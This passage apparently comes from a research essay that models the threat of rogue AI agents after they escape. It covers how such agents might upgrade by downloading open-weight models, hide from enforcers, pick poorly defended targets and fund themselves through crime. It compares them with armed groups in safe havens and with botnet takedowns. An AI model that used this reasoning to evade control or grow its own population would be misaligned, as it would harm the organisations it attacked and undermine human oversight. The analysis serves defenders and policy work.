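However, the cost of reaching any given level of ability is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses two estimates that the compute needed to train a model of fixed quality halves every six to eight months, though it argues that both are misleading. If the compute did halve every eight months, training a model as good as Grok 4 would cost about $84 million two years later. But by then the agent could download an open-weight model at least that good, so it would have little reason to train one.

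Kraprayoon and colleagues conclude that a rogue AI probably couldn't train a better successor with today's methods. They think interfering with the training of a new model inside an AI company might be more practical, if the company's security were weak enough. The company would then pay for the compute. Preventing this requires ordinary security at a few companies, which can afford it.

### How much research AI can do without people

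If an AI could do research better than people, it might find a much cheaper way to train a model, and the table's figures would no longer be a useful guide. The evidence on this is mixed, largely because some of it concerns AI working alone and some concerns AI helping human researchers.

AI working alone still does badly at research that has no clear test of success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

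METR found a similar gap in November. It had been measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person, and that length had been doubling every four months. METR added tasks that require more judgement, including designing new tests for AI models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

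AI seems to greatly speed up AI development when it works with human researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

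Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October, when its safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) came out, the lab saw no significant speed-up, Decrypt reported. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

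The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, although the term often means an AI improving itself with nobody involved. A rogue AI would have to do this work without the scientists. Judging by the tests of AI working alone, it could do most of the engineering but would often choose the wrong project or misjudge the result.

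That obstacle may not last. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, now forecast that in 2027 some company will have AIs so good at research that it would rather lose all its human researchers than lose those AIs. If so, a rogue AI might get comparable ability when open-weight models catch up. Compute would then be its main constraint.

A simple model in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough idea of how much. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally:

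speed of research = √(labour × compute for experiments)

A very successful criminal agent might have 42,000 H100s, about a fortieth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If AI did all the research on both sides, the agent would also have about a fortieth of the labour, because its researchers would be copies running on those chips. It would then take about 40 weeks to discover what OpenAI discovered in one.

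This ignores the compute that each side needs for other things, such as serving customers or, in the agent's case, stealing money. It also ignores other people's published work, which would speed the agent up a great deal. The agent would do better to copy discoveries than to make its own, and the easiest way to copy them is to download a finished model.

### Switching to the next open-weight model

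AI companies regularly spend large sums training models and then give the weights away. An agent that runs on one open-weight model can switch to a better one by downloading and testing it, without having to understand how the developers improved it.

How much this helps depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available private model to match an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

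Other measures give longer delays. The average on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026 is four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. For hacking, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the six to seven months mentioned earlier. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

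| What the test measures | How far behind the best open-weight model is |
|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka, 3 December) | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI, average for 2026) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Mantell and Stewart) | 6 to 7 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The longer delays are probably more relevant to a rogue AI, because it would have to do unfamiliar work in the real world, which resembles a private test more than a public one, and because several of its possible sources of income depend on hacking. The comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released.

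The best open-weight models are also expensive to run. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take at least 14 H100s, which cost about $38 an hour in total, or 25 times as much as the $1.50 machine in the earlier examples. One set of weights can serve many agents at once, so a large population could split the cost, but a lone copy would have to wait for a better small model.

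Even so, this route offers by far the best return of the five. With a few hours' work, an agent could gain several months of progress that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars. But it can never get ahead of the best open-weight model this way, and it depends on companies continuing to release such models. Governments could restrict releases, but Mozilla notes that the US government recently debated a ban and decided against it.

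### Why an agent might refuse to switch

But the new model may not have the same goals as the old one. If a rogue AI's goals come from its weights, replacing the weights would give its money, machines and accounts to a model that might use them for something else, refuse to continue, or report the operation.

Kraprayoon and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that trains its own successor. Like human developers today, the agent couldn't be sure that the new model had the goals it was meant to have. A model from another company is riskier still, because the agent had no influence on its training.

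An agent that took this seriously would also be wary of training its existing weights further, because that could change its goals by accident. It could run more copies, reason for longer and use better software without that risk. But the model limits how much those improvements can help, so its caution would leave it stuck with aging weights.

But many agents get their goals from text. Somebody writes instructions, the harness passes them to the model, and the agent adds notes as it works. People who use AI to write software often change the model and keep the same instructions and files. Such an agent could change models freely, because whatever makes it the same agent is in the text. In Palisade's tests, the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, another company's model, when the researchers told them to.

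Both sides could be right about different agents. If a person tells an agent to earn money and keep itself running, any competent replacement model can read that instruction and carry on. The new model might refuse, as one of the Qwen models did in most of Palisade's trials, but the agent could retrain it or try another. If an agent went rogue because of an odd preference it picked up in training, that preference may not appear in its notes, in which case a new model wouldn't inherit it.

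A cautious agent could test a new model on small jobs before trusting it and keep the old model in charge of the money. But the old model would have to judge a more capable one, which might behave well only until it had control.

In a large population, it may not matter much that some copies refuse to switch models. Suppose half the copies switch and quadruple in number each year, while the other half keep their old weights and only double. Copies that switched would make up 80% of the population after two years and 94% after four. Their goals would depend on the written instructions and on the values of whichever models were available to download. Those values might be better or worse than the original ones, so someone who had studied the first rogue copies could easily misjudge the later ones.

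### Keeping up with the defenders

An agent can improve every month and still become less dangerous if its victims' defences improve faster. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. At that rate, an agent that kept its old weights would fall behind by another 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, roughly every seven months. Better software would make up for some of this at first. After a few years, though, its attacks would mostly fail against anyone with modern defences, and few customers would pay for its work.

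An agent that always switched to the best open-weight model would stay a few months behind the best private models, and its disadvantage would grow if progress sped up. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks the best private models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a delay of 4.4 months, those models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If the doubling time halved and the delay stayed the same, they could complete tasks three times as long.

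The delay could also shrink. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. I wouldn't put much weight on that projection, given how much Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated with models it hasn't released.

Most organisations don't defend themselves with the newest models. If a water company's security tools rely on a model that was the best available a year ago, an agent 4.4 months behind the best current models is still more than seven months ahead of the company's. On Mozilla's figures, the agent could complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as the company's model could. The same agent could therefore be getting weaker compared with a large bank and stronger compared with a small utility, and it would choose to attack organisations like the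 utility.

Like the forum researchers who worry about a slowdown, Kraprayoon and colleagues think a rogue AI is most likely to reach very dangerous abilities before anyone else if AI companies slow down or stop. But a slowdown would also limit a rogue AI that relies on downloading open-weight models, because it could catch up only to the last one released. To go further, it would need hundreds of millions of dollars for its own training run, or a cheaper way to improve its weights.

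## What happened when armed groups could grow in safe havens

Nobody has yet watched a rogue AI grow for years, so the growth argument has not been tested directly. The closest human cases are armed groups with safe havens, where they could recruit, train and raise money with little interference while their enemies mostly tried to limit the harm from attacks. Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza all became more dangerous this way. But the United States and Israel also occasionally attacked them, so none of these cases tests resilience alone.

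### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, 1996 to 2001

Al-Qaeda was weak when it moved to Afghanistan. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, had been living in Sudan until foreign pressure, including United Nations sanctions, turned the Sudanese government against him. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, reports that his companies ran short of money and that an employee who resented a salary of only $500 a month defected to the Americans. When bin Laden left for Afghanistan in May 1996, many al-Qaeda members quit.

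The Taliban, who soon controlled most of Afghanistan, let Osama bin Laden rebuild al-Qaeda there. Its members could come and go without visas, import weapons and carry cash on the state airline. Before September 2001, between 10,000 and 20,000 fighters trained in camps bin Laden supported, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 a year. The 9/11 Commission cites a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda cost about $30 million a year to run. Almost all of that money came from donations.

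Al-Qaeda's attacks also became more ambitious. Before the move, it had mainly paid for and trained other groups. In August 1998 it itself planned and carried out the bombing of two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people. In September 2001 its hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people.

The United States had responded mainly through the courts. The FBI quickly caught several of the men who bombed New York's World Trade Center in 1993, and the 9/11 Commission thought this success gave a false impression that law enforcement could cope with terrorism. In 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism. After the embassy bombings, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and looked for ways to capture or kill bin Laden, but he kept his base there.

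In this case, enforcement against individual plotters wasn't enough while the group could train and plan somewhere the police couldn't reach. Because arrests are a form of interdiction, the case isn't evidence that resilience alone fails.

The al-Qaeda case also fits the growth argument less well than it first seems to. Thousands of people went through the camps, but the Commission thinks no more than a few hundred joined al-Qaeda. The 2001 attacks cost between $400,000 and $500,000, less than the group spent in a week. The harm per member rose far more than the number of members. Al-Qaeda seems to have needed safety and time to choose and prepare a small team more than it needed growing resources.

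### Hezbollah's rockets in Lebanon, 2006 to 2023

Hezbollah is a Lebanese political party and militia that Iran has trained and armed since the 1980s. According to *Hezbollah's Missiles and Rockets*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, it had around 15,000 rockets and missiles before its 2006 war with Israel and fired nearly 4,000 of them in 34 days. The border was then fairly quiet until October 2023, and Hezbollah rearmed during that time. Estimates reported by The Times of Israel put its arsenal at around 150,000 rockets and missiles in 2023.

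A tenfold increase in 17 years is one doubling about every five years. But according to The War Zone, estimates had already reached 150,000 by 2016. If those estimates were right, the stock doubled about every three years for a decade and then grew much more slowly, as it would if it were approaching a ceiling. Analysts may also have kept repeating an old figure, and The War Zone suggests the stock kept growing.

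Outsiders could not count Hezbollah's rockets, and *Hezbollah's Iranian Arms*, from the United States Institute of Peace, reports estimates for 2024 that range from 75,000 to 200,000. The lowest estimate would mean the stockpile had a doubling time of nearly eight years.

Iran supplied most of Hezbollah's weapons, so the size of the stock depended largely on how much Iran was willing to send and how much Hezbollah could hide. The stock didn't grow in the way the growth argument describes, because having rockets didn't bring in money to buy more.

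Harm didn't rise with the size of the stockpile either. Hezbollah kept most of its rockets to deter an Israeli attack, and for 17 years they did little damage. It fired more than 6,000 from October 2023 to July 2024, a much lower rate than the 2,500 to 3,000 a day that one Israeli university study estimated it could fire in a full-scale war. But the longer a defender waits to interdict a stockpile that deters attack, the more harm it risks by acting.

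Absorbing a full-scale attack would have been very expensive. Long War Journal's *Breaking down Hezbollah’s rocket strategy* (2024) puts the cost of an interceptor missile at $40,000 to $50,000 and many of Hezbollah's short-range rockets at $100 to $150 each. Each interception would have cost Israel roughly 270 to 500 times what the rocket cost Hezbollah. Shooting down even 1,000 rockets a day would have cost at least $40 million daily. An interceptor that saves a block of flats can still be worth its price, but Israel would have had to let some rockets through.

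Israel also tried to keep weapons from reaching Hezbollah. In June 2022, for example, it struck Damascus airport to disrupt the smuggling of kits that turn ordinary rockets into guided ones. According to Lawfare, Hezbollah's effort to build precise missiles was largely ineffective, and Israel estimated that the group had only a small number of them. So disrupting the smuggling may have limited the quality of the arsenal, even though its size kept growing.

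Israel had also been preparing a larger attack. Jones and Pinfold's *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* cites two former Israeli intelligence officers who said that the 2024 operation that blew up Hezbollah members' pagers had taken a decade to prepare. Since the war began, Israeli strikes have greatly reduced Hezbollah's stock of weapons, and the fall of Syria's government in late 2024 cut an important supply route, but Hezbollah can still launch significant attacks regularly. The case therefore gives some support to waiting behind good defences, provided the defender uses the time to prepare.

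### Hamas in Gaza, 2007 to 2023

Hamas, a Palestinian militant group, took control of Gaza in 2007. Israel and Egypt imposed a tight blockade, and Israel protected itself with fences, walls, an underground barrier and missile defence. Israel also attacked Hamas repeatedly, with major wars in 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2021.

The Israeli political scientists Inbar and Shamir defended this combination in *Mowing the grass in Gaza*. They argued that Israel needed to "mow the grass" occasionally to reduce Hamas's abilities, while keeping its own population resilient. Gaza is therefore a test of resilience combined with occasional interdiction.

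The table lists published estimates of Hamas's strength. The figures for the 1990s and for rocket range in 2008 and 2021 come from New Straits Times (2023). The 2014 figure is from Business Insider's *Hamas' Armed Wing Numbers In The Tens Of Thousands*. The next estimates of fighters and rockets are from an Israeli commander quoted by Daily Journal. The last row is from *Hamas’s weapons arsenal*, published by INSS, an Israeli research institute.

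| Date | Fighters | Rockets | Longest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | under 10,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2008 | no estimate | no estimate | 40 km |
| 2014 | 10,000 to 20,000 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Between the 2014 and 2021 wars | about 30,000 | about 7,000 | no estimate |
| 2021 | no estimate | no estimate | 230 km |
| October 2023 | 20,000 to 25,000 | 18,000 to 30,000 | up to 250 km |

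The apparent fall in the number of Hamas fighters before October 2023 probably reflects different ways of counting. The Cipher Brief cites estimates of 7,000 to 50,000 battle-ready fighters. Even so, Hamas clearly had more and better weapons in 2023 than in 2008, despite four wars. Israel lost 9 soldiers in the 2008 war and 66 in the 2014 war.

Cutting off supplies also worked only for a time. Hamas at first smuggled many of its longer-range rockets through Egypt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Hamas amassed thousands of rockets to strike at Israel* (2021). When Egypt cracked down on the smuggling after a change of government in 2013, Hamas began making more of its own rockets. Hamas also built many explosive devices from unexploded Israeli bombs, according to INSS.

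Hamas also had money from abroad. Qatar sent millions of dollars to Gaza, with Israel's approval, to keep the territory calm. In 2025 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, concluded that Hamas had diverted this money to its forces and that the policy of calm had allowed a "massive buildup", according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Qatar denies that its aid went to Hamas.

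On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 gunmen from Hamas and other groups crossed into Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The number of men alone can't explain why the attack succeeded in 2023, because Hamas already had at least twice that many fighters in 2014. The attack therefore doesn't clearly support the growth argument, in which an attacker keeps growing behind a barrier until it can break through.

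Mistakes by the defenders explain a lot of it. The Shin Bet obtained versions of Hamas's battle plan in 2018 and 2022 but did not consider it a realistic threat. DW reports that after the 2021 war, Israel's military believed it had dealt Hamas a severe blow and that its underground barrier had almost stopped infiltration. According to Ynet, confidence in the barrier led the army to station fewer troops along it. Jones and Pinfold also blame the intelligence agencies for deferring to false assumptions in the prime minister's office.

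Better-prepared troops might have stopped most of the attackers at the border. But *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (Jewish Insider, 2025) reports that the military's own inquiry found it had believed it could contain Hamas or gradually weaken the group without a large operation. Relying on containment had made the warning signs easier to dismiss. The case is therefore stronger evidence that good defences can make people complacent than that a growing group will eventually overwhelm those defences.

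The interdiction that followed was very destructive. INSS estimated that after four months Hamas had lost 9,000 to 10,000 fighters and that another 10,000 were wounded and out of the fighting. The BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reported that the Hamas-run health ministry had counted at least 48,365 deaths in Gaza by early 2025. After two years of war, DW quoted a researcher who thought Hamas could still regroup.

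### How insurgencies and terrorist groups usually end

Three well-known cases can't show how often a haven leads to disaster. Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND studied 89 insurgencies for *How Insurgencies End* (2010) and recorded whether the insurgents had sanctuary, their term for a safe haven. They call sanctuary voluntary if the host country willingly let the insurgents stay, and involuntary if the country lacked the means to remove them.

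| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed outcome | Still going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Voluntary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

Among conflicts with a clear winner, insurgents won 23 of 38 with sanctuary and only 3 of 16 without it. This doesn't prove that sanctuary caused the victories. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents with involuntary sanctuary did no better than average, and suggest that sanctuary may matter mainly as a sign of wider support from a state. Their finding is weak evidence, though, because it rests on only six decided cases.

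State support seems to matter a great deal. In the RAND study, insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won. In Greece, communist insurgents depended on Yugoslavia for shelter and supplies until it closed its border to them in July 1949, and they were defeated by the end of the year. But the government's army had also improved, and the insurgents had made the mistake of trying to hold territory against it.

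The median insurgency lasted ten years, and governments also became slightly more likely to win the longer one continued. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the growth argument. But most of these governments were fighting the insurgents, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a defender only absorbs attacks.

Some attackers manage without much of a base. Connable and Libicki note that the revolutionary Che Guevara thought fixed bases led to stagnation and guerrillas should keep moving, but also that his methods worked only in Cuba. A small team can do a lot of its work in an ordinary city if nobody is looking for its members. The 9/11 attackers trained in Afghanistan, but a group from Hamburg formed their core.

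Terrorist groups are often much smaller than insurgencies, and Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, examined 648 of them that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 had ended. In his testimony to the US Congress that year, Jones (2008) gave the reasons:

| How the group ended | All groups | Religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Political settlement | 43% | 11% |
| Police or intelligence work | 40% | 73% |
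| Victory | 10% | none |
| Military force | 7% | 16% |

Policing is a form of interdiction, so these figures support the hope that steady enforcement can work, especially against groups unlikely to negotiate. They can't show whether resilience can work on its own, since the study has no category for groups that gave up because their targets had become too hard to attack. Such groups might be counted under politics or policing.

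Jones and Libicki also found that the largest groups lasted longer and achieved their goals more often than the smallest. This seems to support the growth argument, but the largest groups could be large because they survived longer and had more time to grow.

### The groups nobody studies

Researchers choose which groups to study partly by what those groups did, which creates selection bias. Suppose 10 of 100 groups with a haven become dangerous, compared with 2 of 100 groups without one. The haven makes a group five times as likely to become dangerous, but 90% of the groups with a haven never do. Somebody who studies only the 12 dangerous groups will find that 10 had a haven, and may wrongly conclude that havens usually lead to disaster. Researchers can compare the risk with and without a haven only if they also count the groups that never became dangerous.

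The three cases above have this problem, since people study al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas because they became so dangerous. Many other organisations used the same network of camps in Pakistan and Afghanistan as al-Qaeda to train fighters for conflicts in places such as Tajikistan, Kashmir and Chechnya. None of these organisations carried out an attack like the one in September 2001.

The two statistical studies reduce the bias but don't remove it, because they include only groups that started an insurgency or turned to terrorism. A small group that spent ten years in the mountains and then broke up after a quarrel would appear in neither study.

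The bias can also make interdiction look less effective than it is. If the police break up a group before its first attack, the group may never get a name or appear in a database. The groups that appear are therefore more likely to be those that early policing missed.

### How far the comparison holds for a rogue AI

Armed groups grow by recruiting people, who are slow to train and hard to keep. Al-Qaeda lost members over money and its move to Afghanistan. A rogue AI can start another copy of itself without recruiting anyone, as soon as it has a machine to run it on. If it doubled every three months, it would grow tenfold in about 10 months, while Hezbollah's arsenal took at least a decade to grow that much. Israel had years to notice and correct its mistakes, but defenders against a fast-growing AI might not.

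The groups also got much of their money and weapons from outside. Al-Qaeda relied on donations, Hezbollah relied on Iran, and Hamas had help from Iran and Qatar. A rogue AI without a sponsor would have to grow by reinvesting what it earned, and none of these groups clearly grew that way. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether such growth is possible or how long it would last.

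Al-Qaeda needed the consent of the governments that sheltered it, and losing that consent could be ruinous, as bin Laden found in Sudan. Hamas was safer from this because it governed Gaza itself. A rogue AI depends on the owners of its machines much as al-Qaeda depended on its hosts, but it can spread its copies among thousands of owners in dozens of countries. However, closing an account is far easier than persuading a government to expel an armed group, and requires no fighting. A government that protected a rogue AI's machines would be a closer equivalent to the Taliban.

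Human armed groups also commonly weaken when members argue and split, or when they make peace, but this may not be true of a rogue AI. Political settlements ended 43% of the terrorist groups that had ended by 2006. It is unclear what a government could offer a rogue AI, or whether an agreement with one copy would bind the others. Copies that run the same model with the same instructions may also be less likely to fall out than human militants, though they could come to disagree if their instructions or weights changed.

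The defenders' mistakes are the part of this record that best applies to a rogue AI, because people would still be making many of the decisions. American officials took successful prosecutions as a sign that they had terrorism under control, and Israeli commanders took a quiet border as a sign that Hamas was not planning a war. A government could easily make the same mistake if hospitals and banks were coping well with attacks by a rogue AI. It would also struggle to measure the threat. Israel watched Gaza, a strip of land about 40 kilometres long, more closely than almost anywhere else on earth, yet estimates of the number of fighters there differed sevenfold. Copies of an AI on rented machines around the world could be even harder to count.

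The comparison with armed groups is therefore a poor guide to how large a rogue AI could become. It is still a good reason to keep looking for a rogue AI's machines and money even when its attacks are failing, because a low level of harm doesn't prove that the AI is small or has stopped growing.

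## Whether a rogue population settles or runs away

Steady enforcement can keep a population of rogue AIs from growing only if enforcers remove copies as fast as new ones appear. But police units have a limited number of investigators, and cloud providers have a limited number of people to check suspicious accounts. If copies multiply faster than these people can remove them, the population grows even if nobody relaxes enforcement.

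### A model with limited enforcement

Let *N* be the number of machines that rogue AIs are running on. Each month it changes by

*m* + *g* × *N* − *E* × *N* / (*H* + *N*)

- *m* is the number of new escapes a month, each of which adds one machine.
- *g* × *N* is the growth of the existing population, where *g* is its monthly growth rate.
- *E* × *N* / (*H* + *N*) is the number of machines that enforcers remove. *E* is the most they can remove in a month, and *H* is the population at which they work at half that limit.

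*H* depends on how hard the machines are to find. When there are few machines, enforcers spend most of their time searching. Suppose *E* and *H* are both 1,000. Enforcers then remove about 10 machines a month from a population of 10, 500 a month from 1,000, and 900 a month from 9,000. As the population grows, they remove more machines but a smaller share of the total.

Suppose also that 10 agents escape each month and that *g* is 0.33, the rate for an agent that earns $2.00 an hour and pays $1.50 for its machine. These figures are invented, but they show how the balance changes with size.

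| Machines | Added per month | Removed per month | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | about 0 |
| 500 | 175 | 333 | −158 |
| 2,000 | 670 | 667 | about 0 |
| 5,000 | 1,660 | 833 | +827 |

The population settles at about 15 machines. If it falls below that, new escapes build it up again, and if it rises somewhat above, enforcers bring it back down. This is an endemic equilibrium, like the stable population that Kraprayoon and colleagues expect.

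Gains and losses also balance at about 2,000 machines, but that balance is unstable. A slightly smaller population shrinks back towards 15, while a slightly larger one gains machines faster than enforcement removes them and keeps growing.

The same enforcement can therefore succeed or fail depending on how many machines there are when enforcement begins. If enforcers discover the population at 1,500 machines, they cut it to 100 in about 11 months. If they discover it at 2,500, the population grows past 10,000 in about 10 months, although the agents are no more capable and the enforcers have the same staff and powers.

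Enforcers might mistake a rising number of removals for progress even as they were losing. They would remove about 600 machines a month from a population of 1,500 and about 714 a month from one of 2,500.

More frequent escapes also make it easier for the population to run away. With 100 escapes a month instead of 10, the population settles at about 200 machines but runs away if it exceeds about 1,500. With more than about 180 escapes a month, it has no stable level and runs away from any starting size. Preventing escapes therefore matters even if society can tolerate a few rogue AIs.

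### What resilience changes

A 20% cut in the agent's income, from $2.00 to $1.60 an hour, lowers *g* from 0.33 to 0.067. The population then settles at about 11 machines instead of 15, which hardly matters. But the cut also raises the threshold for runaway growth from about 2,000 machines to about 14,000, so enforcers can start much later and still succeed.

If new escapes are few, the threshold is roughly

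*E* / *g* − *H*

Halving the growth rate therefore raises the threshold as much as doubling the number of machines that enforcers can remove. In the example, either change would raise it to about 5,000. Hospitals and banks that make fraud less profitable help the police in this way even if they never report anything.

Without enforcement, *E* is zero, and if *g* stays positive the population grows until it reaches a ceiling. Resilience could be enough if it made *g* negative. An agent that earned $1.40 an hour and paid $1.50 would lose about 7% of its machines a month, and with 10 new escapes a month the population would settle at about 150 without any enforcement. But it is hard to keep *g* negative for every agent, including those that find honest work.

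Resilience can also lower the ceiling on a rogue population by leaving fewer machines to hijack. If growth is logistic rather than exponential, a population with a ceiling of 42,000 machines runs away until it levels off at roughly 39,000. At that size, enforcers would still remove nearly 1,000 machines a month, but the agents would replace them just as quickly.

If the ceiling is below roughly 10,000 machines, growth is slow enough that the agents never add more copies than the enforcers can remove. At a ceiling of 6,000, for example, enforcement would bring a population of any size back down to about 15. So owners who secure their machines, and providers who refuse to rent to unidentified customers, could make runaway growth impossible without shutting down any copies themselves.

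### Enforcement that expands and agents that hide

Governments might expand enforcement once they became alarmed. An *E* of 1,000 may also be too low. Operation Endgame is an international police campaign against the suppliers of criminal software. Its *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* describes a 2026 joint operation in which police from four countries cleaned 14,971 infected websites. If enforcers could remove 15,000 machines a month, the threshold in the example would be about 44,000.

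It isn't clear that they could keep that up. All the websites ran the same software, WordPress, so the police could probably repeat much of the work from one site to the next. But rogue AIs on rented machines would be spread across many providers, each with its own records and lawyers.

Expanding enforcement also takes time, so alarm helps only if enforcement grows faster than the agents do. Suppose that enforcers discover a population of 10,000 machines. They would have to remove about 3,600 a month to stop it growing. If they took six months to expand their capacity, the population would reach about 55,000, and they would have to remove more than 18,000 a month.

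The agents might also try to hide, which would raise *H*. If *H* rose from 1,000 to 4,000, enforcers would remove about 25% of a small population each month. That is less than its growth of 33%, so the population would never settle. But hiding usually slows growth, because a cautious agent turns down work and avoids monitored machines. If hiding also cut *g* to 0.067, the population would settle at about 56 machines. Agents therefore gain from hiding only if it doesn't slow their growth much.

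A hidden population can do harm without growing large. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, reports that the JDY botnet scans for newly disclosed security flaws within hours. It had doubled to 1,500 routers but was still tiny compared with criminal botnets.

Defenders can automate some of their work. Every hour, Cloudflare, which protects websites, blocks about 5,300 attempts to knock its customers offline by flooding them with traffic. More than 90% of these attacks end within ten minutes, so Cloudflare (2026) argues that people are too slow to respond. Blocking the traffic is a form of resilience, and it leaves the attacking machines running. But Cloudflare also gives over 800 networks a list of attacking addresses so that the networks can take those machines offline.

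AI might raise *E* much further. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI companies to help build tools that sort and interpret security alerts, which would let a small team handle many more cases. Closing accounts automatically is riskier because it would also cut off innocent customers. Enforcement may then be limited by how quickly people can check the tools' results.

### The record of botnet takedowns

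Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are the closest thing to a population of rogue agents that enforcers have tried to shrink. Most take orders from control servers, so police and technology companies usually attack those servers.

In October 2020, Microsoft and a financial-industry group used a court order to disconnect servers that controlled the TrickBot botnet. US Cyber Command had reportedly been disrupting it for three weeks, according to Proofpoint (2020). Security Affairs reported that the operators soon tried to add 59 new servers and that Microsoft disabled 58 of them. One provider acted less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it. TechTarget reported that by 18 October Microsoft had taken down 120 of the 128 servers it had identified.

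Removing 94% of TrickBot's servers did not stop it. A year later, criminals used TrickBot to rebuild another botnet, Emotet, as Check Point's *Malware Spotlight* describes. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that TrickBot was again among the targets of a police operation in May 2025.

The authorities had gone further against Emotet. They took over its servers in January 2021 and used them in April to uninstall the program from infected computers. Emotet returned that November, which The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* calls surprising for this reason. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) shows that the control servers came back first and that the number of infected machines rose noticeably only from mid-January 2022. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*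 describes a quiet period from July to November 2022 as a break by Emotet's operators. A fall in activity therefore does not always result from enforcement.

Chinese authorities arrested the makers of the Mozi botnet in 2021, but OODA Loop reports that it went on infecting thousands of machines a day until August 2023. Somebody then sent it a kill switch, probably the developers under pressure from the Chinese authorities. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reports that only a small fraction of the botnet remained afterwards.

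Kimwolf, which mostly hijacked cheap Android television boxes, recovered faster than any of these. It had about 800,000 devices by mid-October 2025, when the network company Lumen was already blocking its control servers. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators restored the botnet within hours, and it grew to two million devices while Lumen kept blocking new servers. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reports that after another takedown Kimwolf went from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days.

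| Botnet | What enforcers did | Size before | Time until active again | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | Disabled servers, October 2020 | over 1 million infected since 2016 | days | no estimate |
| Emotet | Seized servers, January 2021; uninstalled it in April | over 1.6 million | about 10 months | about 130,000 by March 2022 |
| Mozi | Arrested its developers, 2021 | over 1.5 million | it never stopped | over 200,000 in 2023 |
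| Kimwolf | Attacked its control servers, late 2025 | about 2 million | a couple of days | about 2 million |

The sizes are only roughly comparable, because some include every machine a botnet ever infected and others include only those active at the time. The security firm XLab saw 2.7 million internet addresses connected with Kimwolf but estimated that there were around 1.8 million devices, because home internet addresses change and people switch their television boxes off.

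A larger operation followed in March 2026, when American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had over three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf, but a new version had been active since February. It relies on a control address that no company can be ordered to take down. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* notes that the new version may belong to the original operators or to somebody else using the name.

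### Whether botnets have settled at a stable level

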